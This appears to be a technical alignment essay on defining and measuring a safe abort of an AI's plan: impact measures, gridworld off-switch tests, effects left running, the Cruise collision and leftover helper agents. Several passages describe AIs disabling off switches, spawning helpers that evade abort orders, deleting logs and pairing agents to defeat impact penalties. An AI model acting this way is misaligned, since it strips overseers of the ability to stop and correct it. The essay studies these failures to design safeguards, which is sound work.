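$\mathcal G$ is a set of goals, which need not include the agent's own, and $V_g(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued goal $g$, with later rewards counting for less. The absolute value makes gaining an ability count as much as losing one. Turner wanted this because an agent that becomes better at achieving a wide range of goals has gained power.

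To apply this to the leftovers, suppose the agent is still on and achieving a goal is worth $0.99^N$ if it takes $N$ hours. The agent needs an hour to paint or strip a panel, and 100 hours to build its first thousand machines, whose number then doubles every hour. Getting a password from the supplier takes a week, and placing an order takes an hour. For simplicity, each leftover affects only the goals listed beside it.

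| Leftover | Goal | Value if the plan never began | Value after the abort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-painted car | All panels in the original colour | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Half-painted car | All panels pink | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.038 |
| Box of machines | A million working machines | 0.331 | 0.904 | 0.573 |
| Password | An order placed with the supplier | 0.183 | 0.990 | 0.807 |

Averaged over the four goals, the car scores 0.02, the box 0.14 and the password 0.20, the order in which the owner would probably worry about them. But the scores depend on which goals are chosen. If none involved the supplier, the password would score 0. Turner expects a random set of goals might be enough for an advanced agent, because power helps with nearly all of them. For a simpler agent on a factory floor, he suggests goals loosely related to the work, such as cleaning and stacking pallets.

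A measure of the agent's own abilities can't distinguish a clean abort from a dirty one after shutdown, because the agent can then achieve nothing and every $V_g(s)$ is 0. If the agent is idle but on in the baseline world, the score is the average of the third column, 0.61, whether the agent left all three things behind or cleaned up perfectly. If it is off in the baseline world too, the score is 0 either way.

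Turner considered using people's abilities, but he chose the agent's as a stand-in because people's are complicated to define and because he thought the agent would behave better that way. The stand-in fails after an abort, when people can still use the password but the agent can't. One repair is to measure what a standard agent could do if it were switched on in both worlds, as in the table. Another is to use people's abilities and accept the complication.

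Designers can also apply the measure before anyone orders an abort. Turner wants a measure to penalize plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through. His own measure compares, at each step, what would happen if the agent took the step and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped the step and did nothing. He argues that this penalizes such plans because doing nothing resembles being off. In one of his simulations, an agent had to get past a dog without running it over. The agent waited until it no longer risked a penalty for standing idle in the dog's path.

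This comes close to requiring that people can stop a plan at any point. It is stricter than abortability in one respect, because whether a step passes depends on what would happen if the agent then froze. Driving onto a motorway fails that test, even if the car has a good abort subplan, such as pulling over.

Turner's method could also prevent the subplan from running. It scales penalties by the effect of a tiny reference action, making one paperclip. If that effect is zero, the method gives every action except doing nothing a penalty large enough to rule it out. An agent that is certain to be off soon can achieve nothing afterwards, whatever it does now, so making the paperclip has zero long-term effect. The agent should therefore freeze without sending the signal that destroys its machines. Turner treats freezing as a safe failure because people can then take the agent offline, but that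 is reasonable only if nothing else is running.

### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein compare whole worlds, so their approach still works when the agent is off. Their AI maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. They propose several versions of $R$. The simplest describes each possible world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of the values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ is the event that the AI is turned on, then

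$$R = \max_w \bigl\lvert P(V_w\mid X) - P(V_w\mid \neg X)\bigr\rvert.$$

The measure is meant to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes to the world. None of the three leftovers would move prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, so each scores about 0.

Designers could add the car's colour to the list, but the formula can still give a colour change a very low score. Suppose the list consists of the car's colour and ten unrelated coin tosses. Any complete list of values has a probability of at most $1/1024$, so $R$ is at most $1/1024$ even if the car is certainly half pink in one world and certainly not in the other. Adding more uncertain quantities lowers $R$ further. Taking half the sum of all the absolute differences instead gives the maximum score of 1, even for a single pink panel. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could work, but the choice of version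 can change the same car's score from almost nothing to the maximum.

A second version measures how much it matters to know whether the AI was on:

$$R = \max_{u'\in\mathcal U,\; \mathcal S\subset\mathcal F} \bigl\lvert \mathbb E(u'\mid \mathcal S\cup X)-\mathbb E(u'\mid \mathcal S\cup \neg X)\bigr\rvert.$$

$\mathcal U$ is a large set of utility functions, $\mathcal F$ is a set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI was on, and $\mathcal S$ is any selection of those facts. Suppose one utility function is the owner's bank balance. Stripping the car would cost £400 and disposing of the box £20. There is a 2% chance that someone will use the password to order £50,000 worth of paint, an expected loss of £1,000. The formula assigns the password a larger impact than £1,000 because it takes the maximum over facts. One possible fact is that a thief has searched the workshop computer.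 Given that fact, the expected loss might be close to £50,000 if the AI was on, and nothing if it wasn't.

For idle leftovers, this is the best measure so far. It counts what other people might do with them, and its result doesn't depend on whether the agent is on. But someone has to choose the utility functions, and Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to contain more or less everything people may really care about. They suggest the AI might choose the set. The hope behind low impact was to avoid having to specify human values, but this measure still requires much of that work.

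They also consider defining low impact as being undetectable. An ideal observer is given a random share of all the data about the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The measure is the smallest share that would let the observer tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had been on. The larger that share, the lower the impact. After fifty years, all three leftovers would probably be hard to trace. But Yudkowsky wanted an aborted AI to keep log files that show people what it did, and an AI judged by this measure would have a reason to delete them.

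Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. The same applies to repeated aborts. If the limit allows each aborted job to leave one working password behind, a hundred aborted jobs can leave a hundred.

### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested relative reachability and attainable utility in gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues combined each of three baselines (the starting state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction) with each of three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). They tested the first two measures with and without discounting, and attainable utility only with it. They also compared truncated with absolute differences.

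The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all after that. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the one that performed best by the designer's true standard, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

| Environment | Undesired behaviour | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
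|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes a person's food off the belt | Avoids it with every baseline | Fails with the starting state | Fails with the starting state |
| Vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | Fails with initial inaction if discounted | Fails with initial inaction, unless undiscounted and truncated | Fails with initial inaction if absolute; mixed if truncated |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Fails with every baseline | Avoids it with every baseline | Avoids it with every baseline |
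| Off switch | Disables the switch | Avoids it with both baselines tested | Fails with initial inaction if truncated | Fails with initial inaction if truncated |

The sushi result for unreachability is less impressive than it looks. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty against that baseline is therefore always 1, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in this environment.

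The off-switch results are the most relevant to aborting. Turner had predicted in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that relative reachability would fail the off-switch environment and pass his other six. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with an initial inaction baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility failed when truncated to penalize only losses of ability, and passed when they used absolute differences, which penalize gains too. The result therefore depended on whether the measure counted gains, not on whether it used states or goals. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so it can do very little in the baseline world. Disabling the switch only adds to what it can do, and a truncated measure doesn't penalize additions.

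Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also make it harder for an agent to make desirable changes. This problem is much smaller after an abort, when the agent has no task left. The off-switch result, together with the box and the password, is a good reason to measure residue with absolute differences.

Turner's tests compared his method with an agent that only maximized reward. One version of the method planned ahead with a simulator, while another learned its values by trial and error. The learning version had trouble with the dog and the off switch because it couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step. An agent that can't look several steps ahead will misjudge what happens if it stops halfway.

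No one in these tests called off a task and inspected what remained. In the off-switch environment, the episode ends when the agent is switched off, so nothing it leaves behind can have later effects. The results concern whether an agent lets people stop it. The test conditions also favoured the measures, because the researchers chose each penalty weight using a performance score that the agent couldn't observe, and supplied a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

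*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses these ideas, as does Aran Nayebi's proposal for a corrigible agent, which includes attainable utility. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form of relative reachability isn't practical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states, and they suggest using a set of representative states instead. For a language-model agent that works through email, files and web accounts, nobody could list all the states, and the representative ones would have to include those that a password makes possible. A short list of goals, such as placing an order or reading the owner's mail, seems easier to write and check.

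### When every action scores the maximum

A measure can also fail by giving every action the maximum score. Counting the things an action affects fails this way, because every action affects everything in its future, if only minutely. Armstrong and Levinstein reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, for a similar reason. $X$ is certain in one of their two distributions and impossible in the other, so the divergence is infinite however little the AI does.

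In a chaotic system such as the weather, an impact measure may give sensible scores at first but later reach its maximum even for tiny disturbances. Suppose the difference between two weather patterns doubles every day, on a scale where 1 means as different as the weather on two unrelated days. If an AI disturbs the air by one part in a trillion, the difference reaches 1 after about 40 days. A disturbance a thousand times smaller takes about 50 days. After that, both plans get the same score as a plan that deliberately steers a storm.

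If a penalty is the same for every action, the agent pursues its task as if there were no penalty, because subtracting a constant from every option leaves their order unchanged. After an abort there is no task, so all the options tie. Destroying the machines scores the same as leaving them running, and the agent has no reason to prefer the abort subplan. A limit on the residue doesn't help, because every abort fails if the limit is below the maximum and passes if it is at the maximum.

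Relative reachability can approach its maximum even without chaos. In the example with permanent paint, four pink panels already scored 0.94. Ruining the other four would add less than 0.06, because each loss halves the number of patterns still reachable. If a plan has already done a lot of irreversible damage, a careless clean-up can do a lot more while barely raising the score. Measuring the clean-up's damage separately doesn't solve this if both measures use the same scale.

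Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities, which keeps unpredictable changes in the weather from counting as impact but can undercount harm to unknown people. Suppose solvent from the clean-up gets into a river and gives each of a million people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of falling ill. Each person's risk changes little, but we should expect ten more people to fall ill. The measure therefore has to include totals, such as the number of ill people, as well as the state of each person.

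Tests may also miss the failure. Arbital's *Low impact* warns that, as an AI becomes more capable, its model of the world may change from one in which some actions affect some things to one in which every action affects everything. With the simpler model, the AI could carry out its abort subplan correctly in every rehearsal because the subplan has a lower impact score than leaving the machines running, but that advantage could disappear when the model improves.

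### Defining impact or learning it

All these measures require people to choose features, goals, utility functions or weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the weight given to each state could come from human feedback. Two commenters on Arbital's *Low impact* had already argued about whether an AI should learn the whole idea of an important change from such feedback.

The LessWrong copy of those comments leaves out the commenters' names. Paul Christiano made the same case for learning under his own name in comments on Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, so he is probably the critic. The person defending an explicit definition writes "I should edit to clarify", which suggests that this is Yudkowsky, who created the entry.

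The critic proposes an agent that avoids a change if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call it problematic. Nobody would have to define impact for this agent. Suppose it can learn what a big change is but not what an important change is, and that 1% of big changes are important. It can then treat each big change as having a 1% chance of being important, and a reasonable learner should predict at least that well. So if the agent can learn an impact measure at all, it should be able to use one without anybody writing it down. The critic adds that learning has a better record than working things out by hand, and that low impact seems unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition.

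The reply in Arbital's comments is mostly about limited attention. Suppose ten people check an AI's plans, and each can make four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a daily total of 440. If the AI ranks the catastrophic step as the thousandth most worrying, nobody looks at it. The reply also argues that people who understand the core of low impact can better predict how an AI will apply it to new options. An AI trained only on labelled examples might learn a peculiar version of the idea and fail on an odd case, just as certain patterns of static can fool image classifiers.

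Christiano thought it was an empirical question which problems would be hard to learn, and hoped he and Yudkowsky could at least agree on that. In a signed reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that nobody could answer the question before the stage when a mistake would be disastrous, because simple systems might seem to learn the concept perfectly only because their tests resembled their training. He wasn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

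Christiano's approach is easier to build now than it was in 2016, because language models can give an opinion on almost any change described to them. It has a further advantage when a plan is aborted, because the person who gave the order is often there to say whether four pink panels are better than four stripped ones, or whether the 40 cured patients should stay cured. No formula in this section contains that information. Yudkowsky's concern about new options still applies, because a capable AI may leave behind things unlike any of the examples it learned from.

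The argument about big changes is weaker for leftovers. A password isn't a big change by most measures, so an agent that uses size to predict importance has no particular reason to mention it. After a large job, asking the owner doesn't solve this problem, because the AI still has to decide which leftovers to ask about first. If it sorts them by how much matter has moved, the password comes after the flakes of paint on the workshop floor, and the owner may stop reading before reaching it. Sorting them by what someone could do with each one would put the password near the top.

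## Dealing with effects already in motion

An *effect in motion* is a process that the plan began and that continues without further action by the agent. For example, a tank goes on draining, a kiln stays hot for hours, and the paint machines go on copying themselves. A password in a text file is different, because it does nothing until someone uses it. Measuring the impact of an effect in motion at the moment of the abort is of little use, because most of that impact may be still to come.

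### Running down, carrying on, or caught halfway

Some processes end by themselves but can do a lot of harm first, as a tank can when it drains until it is empty. The definition should therefore require that everything such a process does before it ends stays within the limit. Suppose an AI is firing pots when someone calls off the job, and the abort cuts the kiln's power. The kiln can burn anyone who touches it that evening, but by morning it is cold. If its effects until then stay within the limit, the AI should leave the kiln alone, since cooling it quickly with water might crack it.

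Small differences can decide whether a process dies out. Suppose each paint machine makes $m$ copies on average before it wears out. If $m$ is below 1, a population of 1,000 machines dies out, and the expected number that will ever exist, counting the first 1,000, is $1{,}000/(1-m)$. That is 2,000 machines if $m$ is 0.5 and 20,000 if $m$ is 0.95. If $m$ is 1.05, the population tends to grow until the machines run out of materials. An AI that estimates 0.95 when the true value is 1.05 will leave a growing population alone because it expects the machines to die out. When $m$ is this close to 1, the AI should have to stop the process even if it predicts that the machines will die out.

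Other processes carry on indefinitely or grow. A pump that takes one litre a minute from a neighbour's well takes 525,600 litres in a year. Since a process with no end will eventually exceed any limit on its total, the abort subplan has to end it or make it run down. If the process grows, the subplan also has to act quickly. If machines double in number every hour, a subplan that starts three hours late has eight times as many to destroy. Copies of the AI that go on making decisions are even harder to stop, because they can react to the attempt.

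Finally, as with the AI driving on a motorway, doing nothing is not a safe default when a plan is in an intermediate state that is worse than both its start and its finish. A surgeon who simply stops halfway through removing an appendix leaves the patient with an open wound. A surgeon who has to give up the operation might instead close the wound, or finish if the appendix has already lost its blood supply.

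Suppose an AI is moving an online shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and is told to abort after moving 80% of them. Neither database is complete, so the shop can't trade, and it loses one order a minute. Finishing the move takes 10 minutes and loses 10 orders. Moving everything back takes 40 minutes and loses 40. Stopping loses 60 orders an hour until someone repairs the damage. Finishing looks best, unless the owner called off the move because the new database was leaking customers' addresses.

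For plans like these, the definition should require the AI to reach a state that is safe to leave, either by going back or by completing part of the plan. The AI may go forward only if that is the least harmful way to reach a safe state, and it has to stop once it gets there. In the same way, a surgeon may finish removing an appendix and close the wound, but not go on to repair the hernia that was next on the list. An AI with some remaining incentive to complete its plan could describe almost any moment as halfway, so people need to agree before the plan starts which parts of it count as halfway.

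### Simulating the world with the agent idle

Sorting a process into one of these cases requires a forecast. Krakovna and colleagues use an *inaction rollout*, the sequence of states that follows a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. In their example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. The vase is still intact just after the agent acts, so comparing that state with the baseline shows no damage. If the baseline resets at every step, later comparisons show none either, because by the time the vase breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. Comparing inaction rollouts does show the damage, because the vase breaks in the rollout from the state just after the action and survives in the rollout from that state's baseline.

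For an aborted plan, the procedure could go like this:

1. Start a simulation from the world as it stands when the order comes, and run the abort subplan in it. Anything that happens during the clean-up counts.
2. When the subplan ends, keep the agent idle and advance the simulation one step at a time. Everything else carries on, including machines, weather and people.
3. Simulate the same period for the world in which the agent never began.
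4. At each step, record the difference between the two worlds in everything that counts.
5. Stop at the horizon and combine the differences into a total.
6. If chance plays a part, repeat the whole exercise many times.

A third simulation, without the subplan, provides the future inaction baseline for judging the clean-up by itself.

Only the agent is idle in these simulations. If the model also kept people still, it would leave out the neighbour who notices the pump and switches it off, and the child who wanders over to the hot kiln.

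There is more than one way to combine the differences. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared the two rollouts at a single later step. That is simple to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it misses any effect that comes after that step. With an aborted plan it can also miss harm that has come and gone, such as a night of noise from a generator that runs out of fuel before morning. Their own method takes a weighted average over all later steps:

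$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x(s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout from $s$, $V_x$ is the value of that state by some standard $x$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Suppose the value is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The rollout value is then 1 if the vase stays on the shelf and $1-\gamma^2$ if it breaks at step 2, so putting it on the belt lowers the rollout value by $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

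### How far ahead to look

The weighted average has no cut-off, but it gives little weight to slow effects. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a vase that breaks after 100 steps adds a penalty of less than 0.00003. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the penalty to 0.37. But if each step is a minute, the penalty for solvent that takes six months to seep into a well would be negligible with either value.

A fixed horizon ignores all later effects. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent judged over a fixed window can still have an impact after the window closes. Suppose the horizon is 24 hours and the AI's abort subplan seals a leaking pipe with tape that lasts 25 hours. The subplan passes, and an AI judged only on those 24 hours has no reason to look for better tape.

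Lengthening the horizon creates a different error, because the simulation starts to attribute to the plan events that it barely influenced. Suppose a town faces 500 possible misfortunes over the next year, such as car crashes and burst boilers, each with a 2% chance. The aborted plan changes none of those chances, but it does change small things, such as who reaches a junction a second earlier. After a while, these changes cause different misfortunes to happen in the two simulated worlds.

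If the two worlds have drifted so far apart that each draws its misfortunes independently, a given misfortune happens in exactly one of them with a probability of

$$2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 3.92\%.$$

Counting every such mismatch as an effect attributes an average of 19.6 misfortunes to the plan, which supposedly caused about half of them and prevented the rest. The remedy is to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, by averaging over many simulations of each world before taking the difference.

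Averaging only reduces the problem. With 10,000 simulations of each world, chance would still leave a total of about 0.8 of a misfortune across the 500. If the plan caused a tenth of a misfortune somewhere in the town, that total would hide it. A longer horizon brings in more such events, so it takes more simulations to get an equally clear answer.

It makes more sense to give each process that a plan leaves running its own horizon, based on how long it could last, than to use one horizon for all of them. The horizon might be two hours for a draining tank, a night for a kiln and a year or more for solvent in the soil. It also helps to check whether the difference from the baseline is still growing at the horizon. If a pump is still drawing a litre a minute at a 24-hour horizon, the abort should fail even if the total so far is small.

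That check would miss the tape's failure, because the tape still holds at 24 hours and gives way an hour later. To set the right horizon for the pipe, someone has to know that the repair relies on tape and how long such tape lasts. A simulation can predict when the pipe will leak only if it models the tape and its lifespan.

### Stopping at once or acting further

Suppose an AI is cleaning a farm's water tank and has opened the drain valve. When the order to abort comes, the tank holds 6,000 litres and is draining at 50 litres a minute. If the AI stops immediately, the tank will be empty in two hours. Closing the valve first would take three minutes and limit the loss to 150 litres.

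This comparison depends on the horizon. After three minutes, the farm has lost 150 litres either way, so a three-minute horizon gives the AI no reason to touch the valve. After ten minutes, the loss is 500 litres if the AI stopped and 150 if it acted. The full advantage of 5,850 litres appears only after two hours.

But the farmer may have ordered the abort because the AI is faulty. A faulty AI might open the wrong valve and flood a barn. Suppose that such an accident would be as bad as losing 100,000 litres, and that its probability is $p$ if the AI acts further. Acting then costs $150 + 100{,}000p$ litres on average, and it is better than stopping only if

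$$150 + 100{,}000p < 6{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < 5.85\%.$$

If the accident would also leave the drain valve open, the threshold falls slightly, to about 5.5%. The size of the accident matters far more. If it were ten times as bad, acting would be worthwhile only when the probability of an accident was below 0.585%. These figures also assume that the farmer cares only about the average loss. A farmer whom a flood would ruin should accept less risk.

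The AI's record on ordinary days is a poor guide to $p$, because the order to abort is itself evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a sound AI causes a flood once in 1,000 attempts to close a valve, and a faulty one does so once in five. If half of all abort orders are due to faults, then the average risk after an order is

$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \approx 10\%,$$

and the AI should stop dead. On these figures, acting is the better policy only if faults account for less than about 29% of abort orders. The AI can't reliably settle the matter itself, because the fault that led to the order may also distort its estimate of the risk.

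A farmer who has changed their mind about cleaning the tank can reasonably let the AI close the valve, but one who has just watched the AI drive through a fence should not. This is a good reason to have two separate orders, one to stop immediately and one to wind down the plan. Yudkowsky's two buttons from 2016 already provide something like this, although he wasn't thinking of doubts about the AI. Someone who presses a button in a panic may not know what has gone wrong, so people should decide in advance which order is the default. The default for a water tank may differ from the default for an operating theatre.

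### Who should carry out the closing action

An AI can also ask whether to stop at once or clean up first. In a short story by Max Harms, who writes about corrigibility, an agent called Cora is painting a car when her owner, Prince, tells her to go into a coma. Cora worries that obeying immediately could spill paint that is hard to clean up, so she starts putting the brushes away while asking Prince which he would prefer. Prince is happy for her to clean up first, so she does and then shuts down.

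In a companion story, Cora obeys the same order without protest or warning, because her reluctance might come from a flaw in her reasoning. The two stories are compatible as long as asking the question has little downside and doesn't become a way of arguing. Even in the first story, Cora takes further action before Prince replies. This hardly matters with paintbrushes, but it would if the order was given because everything she touched caught fire.

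Asking has other drawbacks. If the AI waits a minute for the farmer's answer, the farm loses another 50 litres. A question can put pressure on the person who has to answer it. If an AI surgeon warns that the patient will die unless it continues, the warning may be true, but the people in the room may not have time to check it. The farmer may also have walked away after giving the order. So the AI needs a limit on how long it waits, and a default that people chose before the plan began.

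Someone else could carry out the closing action instead. Suppose a farm worker can reach the tank in 20 minutes and close the valve in three. The farm then loses 1,150 litres, and if the worker makes no mistakes, letting the AI act is better only if

$$150 + 100{,}000p < 1{,}150, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < 1\%.$$

Having the worker available lowers the acceptable risk from 5.85% to 1%. An AI with a 3% chance of causing the flood should close the valve if the farm is deserted, but should leave it to the worker if one is on duty.

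A simple mechanism might do better than either. For example, the farmer could fit a valve with a spring that shuts it unless the AI keeps sending a signal. Stopping the AI would stop the drain within seconds, and nobody would have to trust the AI to do anything after the order to stop. But this works only where "off" is the safe state. The same mechanism on a ventilator could kill the patient. It also doesn't help with the half-moved database, where someone has to choose between finishing the move and reversing it.

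### The Cruise collision

A driverless car made a collision worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 by pulling over, the obvious abort subplan for such a car. A human-driven Nissan had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the driverless car, which was run by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the collision in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

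The car was travelling at about 18.6 miles an hour when it struck the woman. It ran her over and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The software started the manoeuvre by itself, without an abort order. But it was the kind of closing action an abort subplan contains, because designers had prepared it in advance to get a car out of traffic when something went wrong. The software could make an emergency stop or pull over, depending partly on where it located the impact. Just before the collision, the sensors it used to locate the impact detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classed the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over.

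The car didn't need to move. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but because of an error in its map, it didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. It stopped again because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a sign of a malfunction, and not because it had found the woman. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't recognize what they were.

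Exponent found no evidence that broken hardware or a software fault had contributed, which makes the case more worrying for anyone designing an abort subplan. The danger in the tank example came from an AI that might be faulty, but this car misjudged its situation even though its equipment worked as built. An abort often follows an unusual event, when an agent's beliefs about the world are least reliable. A record of thousands of uneventful pull-overs would have been little help in estimating the risk of this one.

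Comparing the outcome with future inaction isolates the harm the manoeuvre caused. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would still have hit the woman and run her over, but not dragged her. Although future inaction was a terrible baseline for the runaway paint machines, it is the right one here because the question is whether moving was better than staying put.

Nobody can make that comparison without a record of the closing action. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, disclosed the collision but left out the dragging that followed, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

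Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving software and describes an update that, according to the company, would have kept the car stationary in this collision. The update improves how the car chooses between stopping and pulling over, but still leaves the choice to the car. Cruise's fleet will provide no more evidence of how well this works, because the company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

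In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited for a person. Remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. It had begun to move after 1.83 seconds, so if it had stayed still for a little over three more seconds, they would have had a chance to intervene. They would probably have needed longer to work out what had happened, but the car could have stayed stopped while they did. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car where it was.

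Koopman also criticizes the idea of a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach. The term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. He thinks a car should not move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist nearby, including anyone underneath it. This suggests that an AI carrying out any abort subplan should check before each step that the conditions the step was designed for still hold. If it can't tell, it should stay in the safest state available and call for help.

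Waiting has drawbacks too. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the decision to make them move so quickly. He still thinks the risk of moving after a collision justifies a brief wait. He is almost certainly right for a city street with a limit of 25 miles an hour. But in the fast lane of a motorway at night, a stationary car might be hit before the remote staff had connected, so the designers would have to let it move before anyone had checked the scene.

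## Accounting for leftover machines, copies, access and commitments

An aborted plan still leaves things behind after every process has stopped. The paint job might leave flakes of pink paint on the workshop floor, some switched-off machines, a working password for the supplier's ordering system, and a small program that will order more paint at midnight on Friday. The flakes are *inert* because they can't do anything else important. The machines and the password are *dormant* because they do nothing until somebody uses them. The program is *active* because it will place the order unless somebody stops it.

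On Thursday the program looks as idle as the box. Running a simulation forward with the agent doing nothing shows the difference, because the order appears on Friday. Active leftovers therefore belong in the forecast of effects already in motion. The box usually doesn't appear in that forecast, because on most days nobody opens it.

A leftover's class can change with its circumstances. A password becomes inert when it expires. A backup copy of the AI is dormant on a disk in a drawer, but active in a data centre that automatically restores any missing program. Commitments can be classed the same way. A guarantee the AI gave is dormant until someone claims on it, while a signed order is active because the supplier will deliver the goods and send a bill.

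### Whether to count what people could do with a dormant leftover

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will switch on the box of machines within a year, and that doing so would cause £2 million of damage. The expected loss is £2,000, and burning the box costs £20. If we count only what actually happens, 999 times out of 1,000 we will find nothing wrong with leaving the box on the shelf. This is the main reason to count dormant leftovers by what someone could do with them.

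Another reason is that leftovers can make the plan quick to resume. If the AI needed 100 hours to build its first thousand machines and would need six minutes to switch on the ones in the box, resuming would take 99.9% less time than starting again. That is closer to a pause than an abort. Whoever called off the plan presumably had a reason, and they can use the time saved to judge how easily somebody could override that decision, even if nobody can say what harm would follow.

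But the owner may have called off the job because of rain, and may want the machines again on Monday. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting possible uses. Someone could do harm with the ladder, the solvent or the extension lead, and if each item is scored by the worst harm it could do, everything in the workshop scores close to the maximum. An AI that takes every remote possibility seriously might destroy the box and then keep guarding the remains.

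Comparing possible uses with the initial inaction baseline removes much of this difficulty. A ladder left in a garage that already has two adds almost nothing to what people can do there, but the password left in the workshop gives people access they would not have had without the plan. The comparison still requires a forecast of who is likely to use what, and people have to set a probability below which the AI can ignore a possible use. That cut-off should apply to all the leftovers combined, because otherwise an AI could leave a thousand items behind, each just under it.

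If the owner wants to be able to resume, the AI can instead lock the box in a cupboard, give the owner the key and delete its own means of starting the machines. Resuming then stays easy for the owner but becomes hard for everyone else, including the AI. The locked box still counts towards the residue, but weighted by the much lower probability that somebody breaks in.

### Agents that the agent started

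Other agents are the hardest leftovers to deal with because they can respond to attempts to stop them. An agent may have its own passwords, rent a server that the first AI doesn't know about, or start more agents. An agent told to keep ten painters at work will replace the ones that the abort just stopped, even without malice or a programming fault.

Suppose the AI starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and so on for four levels. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents. If each agent passes the abort order down, and each hand-over works 95% of the time, an agent on the fourth level has a $0.95^4$, or about 81%, chance of receiving it. On average, about 20 of the 120 agents would not receive the order. If the order were sent directly to every agent with the same reliability, the average would be six.

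It might work better to give every helper a permission that expires after ten minutes unless the AI's operators renew it. The operators could then abort by no longer renewing the permissions, which doesn't depend on a message reaching the helpers. This fails if a helper can work without the permission, for instance because it has paid for a year of server time in advance, so the AI would also have to keep its helpers from acquiring their own access.

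### Two agents that each judge their impact to be nil

Stuart Armstrong noticed that a second agent can make an impact measure useless. Suppose two AIs have orders to paint ten cars pink. They normally share the work, but if one fails, the other paints all ten. Each AI measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Since the other would have painted all the cars, each finds that it has made no difference, even though together they have painted ten cars.

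Now suppose the two AIs, A and B, have each painted two cars when an order to abort reaches A but not B. The table shows how many cars differ from each of two baselines.

| What A does | Pink cars at the end | Distance if only A had never begun | Distance if neither had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and doesn't tell B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strips its own two cars and doesn't tell B, who repaints them | 10 | 0 | 10 |
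| Passes on the order, and both stop | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Passes on the order, and both strip their cars | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If A uses the baseline in which only A had never begun, the ranking is backwards, with a perfect score for letting B finish the job and the worst score for a complete abort. Measuring the clean-up's damage separately doesn't help, because that measure uses the same baseline and would count telling B as damage.

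The baseline should therefore be defined by the order rather than the agent. If one order set both AIs to work, neither would be working had the person withdrawn that order just before the first step. But if a neighbour separately asked B to paint the street, B would have done that work anyway, and A should not stop it. Applying the definition therefore requires a record of which agents are working under which order.

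The AI may also build the second agent itself. Suppose it builds a backup during Monday's job, and the two carry out the same steps the AI would have carried out alone, so Monday's result looks no different. Tuesday's new job has a new baseline that already includes the backup, so both agents can judge their impact to be nil. Counting leftovers at the end of Monday would catch this, because the backup is a dormant machine that can do everything the AI can.

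Armstrong had also hoped to use such a pair deliberately. Two AIs would split a task with a large effect, such as working out where to aim at an asteroid, so that neither half did much without the other. *High impact from low impact continued* describes a critical flaw in this. Each AI aims to have low impact if the other is off, and it could meet that goal without giving its half of the right answer. For example, it could build a third agent that behaves well while the other AI is off and badly once that AI is on. Aborting only one of the pair would restore the condition that the other's goal assumes, but it wouldn't reverse what the two had already done together.

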